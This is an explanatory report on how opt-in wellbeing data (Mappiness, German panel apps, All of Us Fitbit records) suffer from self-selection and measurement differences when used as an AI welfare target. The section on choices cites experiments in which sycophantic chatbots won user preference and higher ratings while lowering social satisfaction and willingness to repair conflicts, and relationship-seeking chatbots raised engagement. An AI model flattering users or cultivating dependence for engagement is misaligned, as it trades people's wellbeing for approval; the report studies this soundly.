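# Self-selection and cultural measurement differences in the data used to learn human welfare

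## Wellbeing reports and the idea of learning welfare from them

Subjective wellbeing is how a person evaluates and feels about their own life, as they report it. Statistical offices collect these reports in household surveys. According to the OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly rich countries, close to 90% of its members asked a nationally representative sample about life satisfaction by 2023. Phone apps, wearable sensors and online surveys also collect data on mood, sleep and contentment from people who chose to take part. These collections are called opt-in datasets, and nobody knows how likely any given person was to be included in them.

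A developer who wants an AI system to make people's lives go better needs a measurable proxy for "better", and people's own reports of their wellbeing are an obvious candidate. The system's welfare target is the quantity it learns to predict or increase. The target population is the people whose welfare that quantity should represent, which for a widely used system may be everyone. Two features of the data make this population's welfare harder to measure. Volunteers who report their wellbeing through an app differ from people who never installed it, sometimes in the thing the app measures. And a 7 out of 10 from a respondent in one country may not indicate the same level of wellbeing as a 7 from a respondent in another.

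### Ratings of a life

The OECD divides subjective wellbeing into life evaluation, affect and eudaimonia. Life satisfaction, the usual form of life evaluation, is a person's overall judgement of their life. Affect means feelings such as happiness, calm, sadness or anxiety, reported for a moment or a recent period. Eudaimonia is a sense that one is living well and doing worthwhile things. Affect and life evaluation can follow different patterns. *Measuring Experienced Well-Being* (2013), a review by the US National Research Council, cites work in which daily feelings varied with age very differently from life evaluation.

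Researchers sometimes measure life satisfaction with a single question. In the New Zealand study *Daily time-use compositions of physical behaviours*, participants answered "Thinking about your life as a whole, how satisfied are you with it?" on a scale from 0 to 10. The Satisfaction With Life Scale, which Diener, Emmons, Larsen and Griffin published in 1985, has five items. According to the University of Illinois' *Satisfaction With Life Scale (SWLS)*, it is meant to measure "global cognitive judgments", so it leaves feelings aside. TBIMS's *Satisfaction With Life Scale*, a reference entry from a US research programme on brain injury, lists the items. Two are "I am satisfied with my life" and "The conditions of my life are excellent." A third, "In most ways my life is close to my ideal", requires respondents to supply their own standard. The last two concern the past. For one, respondents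 judge whether they have managed to get what mattered most to them, and the other is "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing." Respondents rate each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the ratings add up to a total between 5 and 35, with 20 to 24 counting as average. Someone who got what they wanted but regrets how they got it will agree with the first statement about the past and reject the second, so people with the same total may have given quite different answers.

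The Cantril ladder, which the social researcher Hadley Cantril introduced in 1965, explicitly asks people to rate their lives by their own standard. Gallup, the polling company, uses it in a survey of more than 150 countries. Respondents picture a ladder with steps numbered from 0 to 10, where the top is "the best possible life for you" and the bottom is the worst. They then say which step they feel they stand on now and which they expect to stand on in about five years. Cantril called the scale self-anchoring because each person decides what its two ends mean.

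Gallup nevertheless applies the same cut-offs everywhere. It counts people as "thriving" if they rate their life now at 7 or above and their future life at 8 or above, and as "suffering" if they rate both at 4 or below. In support of this, the suffering group reports more pain, worry and lack of food, as one would expect, and it includes fewer than 1% of people in Denmark but 40% in Zimbabwe. The ladder clearly picks up large differences in how people live, but the contrast between Denmark and Zimbabwe does not help with the much harder question of whether a gap of half a step between two countries with similar incomes reflects a difference in wellbeing.

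### Reports of feelings

Watson, Clark and Tellegen published the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), a measure of affect, in 1988. EMERGE's *Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS)*, an entry in a library of survey measures, lists all twenty of its words. The ten positive words include "enthusiastic", "interested", "proud" and "alert", and the ten negative words include "scared", "upset", "ashamed" and "irritable". Respondents score each word from 1 ("very slightly or not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). Researchers average the two lists separately, so a person can score high on both. Depending on the instructions, the scores may cover the present moment, the past week, the past year or how the person feels in general. The positive list leaves out "calm", "content" and "happy", so a person whose good days are quiet will find few words on it that describe those days.

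Experience sampling measures feelings more directly, by asking people several times a day how they feel and what they are doing. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, used data from a project that signalled participants' phones at random moments in their waking hours. The main question was "How do you feel right now?", answered on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". The data included 1,725,994 answers from 33,391 employed US adults, or about fifty each. Averaging these answers means people don't have to remember their week and sum it up themselves. Killingsworth also asked about life satisfaction on a similar scale, and the logarithm of household income correlated more strongly with life satisfaction (0.17) than with momentary feeling (0.09).

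In most of the phone studies that *Smartphone-Based Ecological Momentary Assessment of Well-Being* reviews, researchers measured wellbeing with one happiness question or a few positive adjectives. Only one team used a full questionnaire, which had 14 items, and just 25 of its 108 participants answered at least two-thirds of the prompts. A welfare target built from phone prompts will therefore mostly reflect momentary affect.

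Kahneman and colleagues devised the day reconstruction method as a less burdensome substitute and first described it in *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (2004), with reports from 909 employed women. Participants write a diary of the previous day, divided into episodes such as commuting to work or having a meal. For each episode they note what they were doing and rate how strongly they felt each emotion on a list, for example from 0 to 10. Researchers can weight the ratings by episode length to get an average for the day. The method relies on people remembering particular events more accurately than moods.

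Day reconstruction seems to give results close to those from prompting people during the day. In a study that the National Research Council describes, Smith and colleagues compared methods on 120 people over 50, of whom 80 had arthritis of the knee. Average happiness was 2.8 with six prompts a day for four days, and 2.7 with day reconstruction. Participants who looked back over the four days as a whole exaggerated both their happiness (3.0) and their pain (1.5, against 1.2 from the prompts). The sample was small and unusually prone to pain, so the methods may agree less closely in other groups.

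Many people keep records like these for their own use. Tracking one's own body and mood is known as the quantified self. Belli (2016), in *Unhappy?*, distinguishes passive data, which sensors collect automatically, from active data, which users enter themselves, usually when prompted. Mood data are mostly active. Belli argues that happiness apps do not record moods neutrally, because many of them are based on positive psychology, the study of how to cultivate wellbeing, and coach users towards its picture of a good life while logging how they are doing. If that is right, the people who keep using such an app may be the ones who like that picture, and the coaching may change what they mean by a high score. Belli closely reads the apps but does not measure either effect.

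### Why not learn from choices

Developers usually have evidence of what people want that is easier to collect, such as what they click on, which answers they pick and how they rate them. A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts, as a single number, how highly people would judge an output such as a chatbot's answer. Developers fit it to human judgements and then train the AI system to produce outputs that score well. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) observe in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* that most research on matching language models to human preferences maximises one scalar reward in this way.

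The argument for adding wellbeing reports is that people's choices can go against their own wellbeing. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a media platform that wants to maximise its users' utility but can observe only their engagement. The users have inconsistent preferences and sometimes choose mindlessly or short-sightedly, so they can spend long sessions on the platform and get very little out of them. Changes to the content that raise engagement can make users either happier or less happy. Engagement can even climb steadily until users abruptly quit, and a platform that tracks only engagement would mistake that climb for success.

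The effects look modest on real platforms. Allcott, Stroud, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared people who deactivated Facebook for the six weeks before the 2020 US election with people who deactivated it for only the first week. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041.

Experiments with chatbots bear more directly on how developers train AI. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let 500 people talk briefly with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic (it affirmed whatever the user thought), one neutral and one challenging. Of these participants, 54.6% most wanted to keep talking with the sycophantic one. In a separate three-week trial with 1,364 participants, people who used the sycophantic chatbot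 reported lower satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale). The difference is small, and the researchers had preregistered the measure as exploratory.

Ratings of answers are open to the same problem. In the live-chat experiment of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants discussed a personal conflict with a chatbot. Compared with participants who talked with a non-sycophantic version, those who talked with a sycophantic one rated its responses as better and trusted it more, but were 10% less willing to repair the conflict. Such willingness is plausibly good for wellbeing, though it is not the same thing.

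People's reports also depend on when they are asked. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed 2,028 UK adults through four weeks of weekday conversations and varied how strongly the chatbot sought a personal relationship. At the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Participants also grew sadder about conversations ending, and this sadness increased faster with the relationship-seeking versions. After a month, emotional health did not detectably differ between the two groups. Developers typically collect preferences in single interactions, when the relationship-seeking versions appeal most.

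Wellbeing reports contain information that choices leave out, but they are not necessarily the correct measure of welfare. People may accept a slightly worse mood in order to get news or keep up with friends on Facebook, in which case their choice is not a mistake. Reports also conflict with one another. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants felt better after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than after talking to the others, so a system trained on mood at the end of a chat would also have learned to flatter. How useful the information in wellbeing reports is depends on who supplied them and what their numbers mean.

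### From latent wellbeing to a fitted model

Let w be a person's latent wellbeing, the unobserved level that a score is supposed to indicate. It may be a level of life satisfaction or of affect over some period, depending on the question. Let S = 1 if the person's report enters the dataset and S = 0 if it does not. A person who does report gives a score r:

r = a + b × w + noise

The intercept a is the expected score at a reference level of wellbeing, set here at w = 0. The loading b is how many points the score rises when w rises by one unit. Noise covers accidents such as a careless tap on the screen. A developer then fits a model to the reports, usually to predict r from facts about a person's situation.

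A straight line is a simplification, because answer scales have ends. Earlier researchers, using yes-or-no questions, had reported that day-to-day feelings stop improving above an income of about $75,000 a year. Killingsworth points out that over 70% of the answers from even the poorest respondents were already at the top of that scale. Near such a ceiling b is close to zero, because w can keep rising while r cannot. On his continuous scale only 5.5% of answers were at the ceiling, and he found no plateau. The straight line is still good enough to show the two places where the chain from w to the fitted model can fail.

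One problem is that S, whether a person is in the dataset, may depend on w, their wellbeing. If people who feel low are more or less likely than others to install a mood app, the model learns from an unrepresentative part of the target population. This is self-selection bias, error that arises because participants differ from non-participants in what researchers are trying to measure. This bias can also enter after enrolment. The National Research Council notes that missed answers are not random even when the prompts are, since a person in the middle of a fight with their spouse, or watching a child's first steps, may well ignore the phone. It also warns of low response rates in some vulnerable or distressed groups. Killingsworth knew of no experience-sampling study with a representative sample, including his own. Rosenfeld and Xu argue that even an equally weighted average involves a judgement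 about whose benefit counts for how much. An opt-in dataset gives no weight at all to anyone with S = 0.

The values of a and b may also differ between groups. In an invented example, a = 0 and b = 1 in one country, while a = 2 and b = 0.5 in another. People at w = 4 report a 4 in both countries. At w = 8 they report 8 in the first country and 6 in the second, and at w = 2 they report 2 and 3. Someone who sees only the scores cannot tell whether wellbeing is more equal in the second country or whether people there keep to the middle of the scale. Translation is one possible source of such differences, and the OECD advises numbered steps over labels like "somewhat satisfied" partly because the labels are hard to translate consistently. The survey method can also shift scores within a country. Respondents report higher wellbeing on average by phone than face to face, and somewhat lower wellbeing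 in web surveys, although the web difference may be slight.

More data of the same kind reduces noise but corrects neither fault. Moods vary from day to day, and averaging over many days smooths out this variation when the target concerns months or years. But suppose that half of a population has w = 8 and half has w = 4, that everyone reports w exactly, and that the happier half is three times as likely to join. The average score in the dataset approaches 7 as reports accumulate, while the true average is 6. A thousand times as many reports from the same app would only bring the average closer to 7. Likewise, more reports from the second country in the earlier example would make the estimate of its average score more precise but leave its a and b unknown.

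## Who joins happiness apps and wearable studies

To enter an opt-in dataset, a person must own a device that runs the app, hear about the study, agree to take part, answer enough questions to be of use, and continue past the first few days. S, which indicates whether someone's report enters the dataset, equals 1 only for people who pass all five stages. Small differences between groups at each stage therefore compound. If the members of some group were 80% as likely as everyone else to pass each stage, they would be only about a third as likely to end up in the data (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

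Researchers can usually tell how participants differ from the population in age, income or race, but rarely how they differ in wellbeing, because nonparticipants don't report theirs. A few research teams get around this by inviting everyone on a list of people they already know something about and seeing who takes part.

### Track Your Happiness and Mappiness

Early apps showed that researchers could collect huge numbers of momentary happiness reports without paying participants. Killingsworth and Gilbert built Track Your Happiness, which later supplied the data for Killingsworth's study of income. Ludwigs, Veenhoven and colleagues (2019) report in *Can Happiness Apps Generate Nationally Representative Datasets?* that within a few months of being publicized, the app had gathered over 250,000 ratings from more than 5,000 people in 83 countries.

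Mappiness followed in Britain in August 2010. The free app ran only on Apple devices. It beeped at random moments, twice a day by default, and users then rated their happiness on a sliding scale and reported where they were, whom they were with and what they were doing. In *Happiness is greater in natural environments*, MacKerron and Mourato (2013) analysed 1,138,481 responses from 21,947 people in the UK in the first six months. They believed this was the largest experience-sampling study ever run. Ludwigs and colleagues give higher totals for the same period, 1.5 million ratings from 32,000 participants, presumably because they include answers that MacKerron and Mourato filtered out, such as those that came too long after the beep. Only 7,000 of the 32,000 were stable users. By the time MacKerron and Mourato published *Mappiness* (2020), the app had collected millions of reports.

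The users of both apps were volunteers rather than a drawn sample. People found Mappiness through television, radio, newspapers, social media and a two-week feature in Apple's App Store. In return for their answers, they got charts of their own happiness in different settings, which probably appealed mainly to people who were curious about their moods.

The users were young and well off. Their median household income was about £48,000, almost twice the UK median, and 66% of them were under 35, compared with 29% of UK adults. Retired people made up 22% of the adult population but only 0.5% of participants, or about 110 people in a dataset of more than a million responses. To restore retired people to their proper share, an analyst would have to count each of them about 44 times, and 110 owners of Apple devices would then represent every pensioner in the country. The sex ratio was much closer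 to the population's, with men making up 55% of participants and 49% of the population.

Participants also contributed unevenly, giving between 1 and 737 responses each, with a mean of 52. Only 14% were still responding when the researchers assembled the data. Averaging over responses instead of people would give more weight to the most persistent users. Some moments were missing for everyone, since people can't answer while driving or in a noisy club, and phone reception was patchier in the remote countryside.

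MacKerron and Mourato state that their sample is not representative. This mattered less for their own question, because they compared each participant's happiness in green places with the same participant's happiness in towns. Anyone using the data to estimate how happy people in Britain are could not rely on such a comparison.

### Offering an app to a representative panel

Ludwigs and colleagues tested what happens when interviewers offer a happiness app to a representative sample. They used the innovation sample of the German Socio-Economic Panel, a smaller sample that this household survey uses to try out new questions. After a 45-minute interview, the interviewer asked each person whether they owned a smartphone. Those with an Android phone or an iPhone watched a video about the app and could then sign up. Interviewers personally invited everyone with a suitable phone, so the study largely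 removes the problem of people never hearing about the app.

The app combined experience sampling with day reconstruction. For one week it sent four short prompts a day and asked for a diary of the day's episodes each evening, about an hour and a half of work in total. In the first wave, participants received only graphs of their own happiness. In the second wave, a year later, the researchers offered different people a €50 Amazon voucher for completing at least 20 of the 28 prompts and six of the seven diaries.

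| | First wave (2015–16) | Second wave (2016–17) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for completing the week | None | €50 voucher |
| People interviewed | 2,135 | 1,869 |
| Owned an Android phone or iPhone | 52.9% | 56.2% |
| Took part | 3.9% (84 people) | 20.0% (374 people) |
| Gave good data | 1.1% (24 people) | 17.4% (326 people) |

"Took part" means downloading the app, answering its opening survey and filling in a single diary. "Good data" means reaching the threshold for the voucher. Fewer than three in ten of those who started reached it without payment, compared with 87% with payment. Most happiness apps don't pay their users, so the first wave is the better guide to them, though even its participants had an interviewer with them in person. An app that people have to find for themselves would presumably reach an even smaller share of the population.

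Older people were the most underrepresented. In the paid wave, 50.5% of people in their twenties took part, compared with 17.2% of people in their fifties, 6.0% of those in their sixties, 1.4% of those in their seventies and nobody over 80. Phone ownership explains part of this, because 92% of people in their twenties had a suitable phone and only 16% of people in their seventies did. But even among people with a suitable phone, 55.1% of those in their twenties took part, compared with 9.1% of those in their seventies.

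In the paid wave, employed people were much more likely to take part than people without a job (25.3% against 14.4%), but this difference disappeared among smartphone owners. Giving everyone a smartphone might therefore close the employment gap, but much of the age gap would remain.

The voucher seems to have attracted mainly young people. Between the two waves, participation rose from 8.6% to 50.5% among people in their twenties but fell from 2.8% to 1.4% among people in their seventies, or from about nine people to about four. Payment produced far more data but made the age profile more lopsided. Women were almost twice as likely as men to take part without payment (5.1% against 2.7%), but there was no clear difference between the sexes in the paid wave.

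The researchers did not randomly assign people to receive the voucher. They interviewed one set of people in one winter and another set a year later, when more Germans owned smartphones and attitudes to them may have changed. Interviewers in the first wave also had no instructions to help people install the app, which Ludwigs and colleagues think lowered participation. Given the fivefold difference between waves, the money very likely mattered, but these comparisons cannot show how much of the difference it caused.

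A more important gap for anyone interested in a welfare target is that Ludwigs and colleagues did not compare the happiness of participants and nonparticipants. They compared the two groups on age, sex and employment, and left education, income and other characteristics for later work. Their results show that older people were missing, but not whether those missing people were less happy than participants of the same age.

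### Who agrees, and whether mood matters

Stone, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *A population-based investigation of participation rate and self-selection bias*, measured how many people would join a study of everyday mood and health. A marketing firm picked 3,000 people in the United States and supplied each person's age, sex and race. The researchers sent each person a letter about the study, with a $2 bill inside and the promise of a $10 gift card for a short survey. They had guessed that 20 to 25% would be interested. Of the 2,938 people the letters could reach, 85.9% never replied. The survey was completed by 202 people (6.9%), and 61 (2.1%) eventually agreed to take part in the study.

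The researchers told each person who got as far as hearing the details about one of three studies, chosen at random. All 26 people who heard about a single 40-minute online survey agreed to do it. So did 18 of the 23 who heard about three prompts a day for a week, and 17 of the 25 who heard about six prompts a day for a fortnight. None of these studies ran; the researchers only wanted to know who would sign up, and told people so at the end. Repeated prompts put off about a quarter of the people who heard about them. But almost everyone else had dropped out earlier, before learning whether the study would involve prompts or an ordinary questionnaire. The groups are tiny, but the result suggests that a one-off online survey has much the same selection problem as an app.

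White people were more likely than others to end up agreeing (2.45% against 0.88%), and women more likely than men (2.96% against 1.74%). Stone and colleagues had data on more characteristics for the 202 people who filled in the survey. Among them, people with household incomes of at least $75,000 agreed more often than people with less (39.6% against 24.3%). So did people who scored high on openness to experience, a trait marked by curiosity and interest in new ideas, and people who said they were interested in research on daily feelings. People who took between two and four surveys a year agreed most often (51%), while those who took none and those who took eight or more agreed only about 20% of the time. The researchers tested some two dozen characteristics, so we would expect about one to appear significant by chance, and the income result is weak enough to be that one. The results for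 openness and interest in feelings are much stronger.

The survey also included the Cantril ladder. People fairly high on the ladder agreed 31.5% of the time and people fairly low 29.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Current mood made no detectable difference either.

This is the most direct evidence on whether S depends on w, and it is somewhat reassuring but limited. With 202 people, the study could have missed a modest effect. A more serious problem is that all 202 had already accepted an invitation letter about mood and health that more than 2,700 others ignored or declined, and nobody knows where those others stood on the ladder. If feeling low makes people throw such letters away, that effect would have occurred before Stone and colleagues could measure it.

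Researchers who recruit from an existing panel can study the people who decline, because they already have those people's answers to earlier questions. In *Non-participation in smartphone data collection using research apps*, Keusch, Bähr and colleagues (2022) invited 4,293 Android phone owners aged 18 to 64 from a German panel on work and poverty to install an app called IAB-SMART. The app asked occasional questions and, with permission, recorded location, physical activity, app use, call and text logs, and some features of the user's contact list. Participants could earn between €60 and €100 over six months, depending on the offer they received. Of those invited, 14.5% installed the app and 10.8% supplied every type of data at least once.

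These rates come from people who had already shown they would answer surveys, and Keusch and colleagues expect lower rates from a fresh sample of the public. The longest-serving members of the panel were 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to take part than the newest, a gap the researchers attribute to trust built up over the years. Age mattered again, with people in their late fifties 16 points less likely to install the app than the youngest group. People with a post-secondary degree were about 6 points more likely to take part than those with only primary schooling, and German citizens were 5 to 7 points more likely than non-citizens.

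Because the panel had already interviewed everyone invited, Keusch and colleagues could calculate how far participants' answers differed from those of the whole invited group. People who used no social media made up 39.1% of those invited, but their share was 8.3 percentage points lower among those who installed the app. People without work made up 42.8% of those invited, and their share was 5.9 points lower among those who supplied every type of data. The comparison did not cover happiness, but it did cover how included people felt in society. The share who felt highly included was 1.9 points higher among participants than in the invited group, a difference that could easily be chance. People low in neuroticism, the tendency to worry, feel down and get upset easily, were overrepresented by 4.0 points, which was not statistically significant either.

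Schoedel, Reiter and colleagues (2026), in *Person-related selection bias in mobile sensing research*, studied who takes part in research in which a phone records its owner's behaviour. They used two panel studies, with 1,673 and 2,337 people, to compare participants with those who declined and those who said they would take part but did not. In both panels, people were more willing to take part if they were younger, male, more open to experience or less neurotic. These effects were small to moderate, about as large as those for ordinary online surveys.

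The result for neuroticism deserves more attention than the others because neuroticism is tied to affect. Neuroticism scores depend partly on how often people report feeling tense, sad or upset, and the negative list of the PANAS measures much the same feelings. If less neurotic people join more often, the dataset will, almost by definition, contain too little negative affect. Correcting the sample for age, sex and income would not remove this error unless those characteristics accounted for the difference in neuroticism. Openness is less worrying because it relates more to people's interests than to how good they feel.

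Stone and colleagues found no significant effect of neuroticism, but people with lower neuroticism scores agreed to take part slightly more often (34.1% against 30.2%). Counting the finding above and the IAB-SMART figures, three studies show this pattern, though it was statistically significant in only one. A small bias towards calmer people seems most likely.

This pattern may not hold for commercial apps, because all three teams sent invitations and observed who accepted. Such studies miss people who feel low and search an app store for a mood tracker, and these people would lower the average mood of an app's users. People might join a meditation app for help and a research app out of curiosity, in which case data from the two would have errors in opposite directions.

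The phone people own also affects who joins. In two further comparisons, of 1,218 and 5,123 people, Schoedel and colleagues found that Android owners were less educated and less extraverted than iPhone owners, and had lower incomes. Mappiness ran only on Apple devices and IAB-SMART only on Android, so the two apps drew on different kinds of people even before anyone chose whether to join. Extraverts tend to report more positive feelings, which is another reason to suspect that the average Mappiness user was happier than the average Briton.

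### Answering and staying

How long participants stay depends a good deal on what they have to do. Mappiness users answered questions without pay, and most had stopped within six months. IAB-SMART mostly ran in the background and paid its users, and more than 80% of them had at least 180 days of data at the end. Even so, more than half of the scheduled location readings were missing, because of phone settings, other apps or people switching their phones off.

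Support can also keep hard-to-reach people in a study. Keusch and colleagues describe a project in Newark, New Jersey, that invited 152 men who had recently left prison to answer daily questions about their emotional wellbeing, work and social life. The researchers gave them Android phones to keep, with unlimited calls and data during the study. Of the 152 men, 135 started sending data and 63% were still in the study after 12 weeks. Participation was far higher than in any of the German panels, whose members led much more settled lives. However, providing phones and data plans to a few million participants would be expensive.

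### Own Fitbits and free ones

A wearable sensor collects data without hourly input from its owner, but somebody has to buy it first. *Participant Contributions to Person-Generated Health Data Research Using Mobile Devices* (Song, Ashton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies that collect health data from phones and wearables. Of the 28 original studies that stated who owned the devices, 21 relied on participants' own devices.

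The best evidence on how self-selection affects wearable studies comes from All of Us, a programme of the US National Institutes of Health that aims to collect health data from at least a million people. Participants who already have a Fitbit can share its records, including those from before they joined. In 2021 the programme began sending free Fitbits to invited participants to reach people whom such research usually misses. *The All of Us Research Program's wearables dataset* (Patten, Preble and colleagues, 2026) compared 32,035 people who brought their own device with 22,474 who received one.

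People with their own Fitbit were more likely to be white than people with a free one (77.3% against 55.1%) and less likely to have household incomes below $25,000 (9% against 23%). The free-device group had a much larger share of people over 65. More of the people in it had serious difficulty walking or climbing stairs (15.8% against 7.7%), and more had serious difficulty concentrating, remembering or making decisions because of a physical, mental or emotional condition (19.5% against 11.3%).

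The own-device group also took more steps, with a median of 6,867 a day against 5,797 in the free-device group, and slept slightly longer, with a median of 6.8 hours against 6.6. Developers use steps and sleep as inputs to models that predict wellbeing. The figures that Patten and colleagues give for separate groups make it look doubtful that giving more weight to the kinds of people who rarely own a Fitbit would correct for the difference.

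| Median daily steps | Own device | Free device | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6,867 | 5,797 | 1,070 |
| Aged 18–24 | 7,150 | 6,509 | 641 |
| Aged 25–34 | 6,954 | 6,272 | 682 |
| Aged 35–44 | 6,861 | 6,068 | 793 |
| Aged 45–54 | 6,906 | 5,603 | 1,303 |
| Aged 55–64 | 7,140 | 5,480 | 1,660 |
| Aged 65–74 | 6,484 | 5,856 | 628 |
| Aged 75–84 | 5,249 | 5,034 | 215 |
| White | 6,898 | 5,413 | 1,485 |
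| Black | 6,346 | 5,538 | 808 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 7,178 | 6,733 | 445 |
| Asian | 7,490 | 7,038 | 452 |

People with their own device walked more in each of these age bands, and the gap is larger among white participants than in the whole sample. Weighting by age changes only how much each band counts, so it cannot remove differences between people of the same age who did and did not buy a device. As a rough check, weighting the own-device medians by the free-device group's age mix lowers the own-device figure by fewer than 200 steps, compared with a gap of 1,070. Weighting by race instead changes almost nothing. Patten and colleagues did not test the differences within groups for statistical significance, though most of these groups contain thousands of people. They also do not report step counts by income or disability, and weights that included those might reduce the gap more.

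The comparison shows that two groups of Americans of the same age, or the same race, can behave quite differently depending on how they came to be in a wearable dataset. It does not show that owning a Fitbit adds 1,070 steps, or that owners in general walk that much more than non-owners. The programme did not invite people to the free-device group at random, and some of the gap must reflect that group's poorer health and mobility. The periods also differ, since some own-device records go back to 2009, while the free-device records start in 2021, after the pandemic had disrupted people's habits.

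Giving out free devices brings in many of the people missing from data collected on participants' own devices. Fulda, Waxse and colleagues (2026), in *11 million days of longitudinal Fitbit data reveal novel future health insights*, compared a smaller sample of the own-device and free-device groups with all 351,212 All of Us participants who had health records. People with incomes under $35,000 made up 30.5% of all participants, 12.6% of the own-device group and 30.8% of the free-device group. The match between the free-device group and all participants is less exact than it looks, because a fifth of all participants did not give their income. Free devices closed only about half of the gap for Black participants, who made up 16.5% of all participants, 4.8% of the own-device group and 10.4% of the free-device group.

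Fulda and colleagues had at least a year of data from 79.1% of people with their own Fitbit but only 18.6% of people with a free one. This gap may reflect when people received the free devices rather than how soon they stopped wearing them. According to Patten and colleagues, the programme expanded the free-device scheme sharply between April and June 2023. The records end that September, so many participants could not have had a year of data even if they wore the device every day. A model that requires a full year of records would still exclude most people with free devices, and undo much of what those devices achieved.

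Wearable records also have missing days, and Patten and colleagues warn that people may take a device off for reasons connected with their health or mood. If someone stops wearing a Fitbit during a bad month, the record will show mostly the better months.

### Why neighbourhoods look alike when people do not

*Demographic and Socioeconomic Factors Associated with Fitbit Ownership* (Carrier and Navalta, 2026), a study of the same programme, seems at first to contradict this. It compared the 52,860 All of Us participants who had a Fitbit on record with the 580,687 who did not. The two groups lived in areas with similar median household incomes, averaging $65,999 for owners and $64,848 for non-owners, and similar poverty rates, at 14.5% and 15.7%. When Carrier and Navalta held other features of the areas constant, each additional $10,000 of area income was associated with 12.5% lower odds of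 having a Fitbit.

The definition of ownership is part of the explanation. Carrier and Navalta counted anyone with a Fitbit record as an owner, including people who had received their device from the programme. They could not separate these people from other owners, whereas Patten and colleagues did so using consent records and start dates. Directing free Fitbits towards poorer communities will weaken or reverse the link between income and having one. Carrier and Navalta also suggest that richer people may prefer other brands, such as the Apple Watch.

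The other part is that Carrier and Navalta knew the income of areas, not of people. Each area covers all the addresses that share the first three digits of a US postcode, and everyone in it gets the same figure. Suppose half the households in an area earn $100,000, half earn $30,000, and only people in the richer half own a Fitbit. An analyst who has only area figures will record the average, $65,000, for owners and non-owners alike and find no difference between them. Carrier and Navalta acknowledge this limitation.

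Their own data on individuals show the kind of difference that the area figures can hide. White people made up 69.7% of those with a Fitbit and 55.3% of those without, while Black people made up 7.7% and 16.5%. Patten and colleagues also report sharply different individual incomes for people who bought a Fitbit and people who received one. Similar neighbourhoods are therefore weak evidence that a wearable dataset represents the people who live in them.

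All of Us participants are all volunteers, and Patten and colleagues note that the Fitbit users among them are older, more often female and more educated than the US population. Even the people given free devices had already joined a national health study, and people who never joined may differ from them in ways that neither comparison can show.

### Evidence from other countries

Most of these findings come from the United States and Germany. Keusch and colleagues review some earlier work from elsewhere in Europe, little of it about wellbeing. In the Netherlands, researchers invited more than 7,000 members of a national panel to a smartphone study that recorded how they spent their time and tracked their location over two days. Of those invited, 19% took part. Those who completed every part of the study had reported more time at work and less time watching television than those unwilling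 to take part. When another Dutch team asked survey respondents to share their location once, 46% did. In Britain, women and younger people were more likely to join an app-based study of household spending.

The errors can also be small. In a mobile web survey on the same Dutch panel, non-response affected only two of 19 measures of technology use, lifestyle and politics, by less than 3 percentage points each. A short survey on a well-run panel may therefore be nearly accurate even with a low participation rate.

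All of these are rich countries where smartphones are common. Comparable evidence from Africa, Asia and Latin America is scarce, and Ludwigs and colleagues caution against applying their German results to other countries. Where fewer people own smartphones, requiring one probably excludes more of the population than it did in Germany in 2015, when about half of the panel had no suitable phone. Having users in many countries does not solve this. The 5,000 early participants in Track Your Happiness came from 83 countries, an average of about 60 per country. A few countries probably supplied most of them, so many of the others probably had only a handful.

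## What self-selection does to averages and to relationships

Stone and colleagues found only a slight difference in life evaluation between people who agreed to join a mood study and people who declined. Whether that difference matters depends on how much error it causes in the dataset's average, and Meng (2018) gives an exact formula for this error in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*.

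### The error of an average

Suppose that a target population has N people and that n of them are in the dataset. Each person has a score r, which is what they would report if asked, and S is 1 for participants and 0 for everyone else. Let f = n/N be the share of the population that takes part. The participants' average is the sum of their scores divided by n. This equals the average of S × r over the whole population, divided by f. Subtracting the population's average gives

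participants' average − population average = [average of (S × r) − f × average of r] / f

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of S and r, which equals their correlation multiplied by their two standard deviations. Since S is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f leaves √((1 − f)/f), which is the same as √((N − n)/n). The result is

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

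Here ρ is the correlation between taking part and the score, and σ is the standard deviation of scores in the population. The formula is exact. Random sampling keeps ρ extremely close to zero, but ρ is positive if people with high scores take part more often.

Mappiness was used by 32,000 people in its first six months. If the target population is 50 million adults, the square root is about 39.5. If ρ is 0.005, the error is then about 0.2 standard deviations, or 0.4 points on a 0–10 scale with a standard deviation of 2. A random sample of m people has a typical error of σ/√m, so a random sample of about 26 people would have a typical error of the same size. An analyst who treated the 32,000 as a random sample would report a 95% margin of error of about 0.011 standard deviations and miss the true average by about 18 times that margin.

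A correlation as small as 0.005 is substantial when so few people join. If half of the 50 million people are happy and half are unhappy, the correlation reaches 0.005 when 77 in every 100,000 happy people join and 51 in every 100,000 unhappy people do. Happy people are then one and a half times as likely to take part. Even if every participant were happy, the correlation would be only 0.025.

Nobody knows ρ for a happiness app, because everyone in the dataset has S = 1 and the data therefore contain no direct information about how S and r are related. Researchers can calculate ρ only when they learn the true average from another source, such as an election. Meng compared a large survey with the result of the 2016 US presidential election and estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for whether people said they would vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or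 2.3 million people, are about as accurate as answers from 400 people chosen at random.

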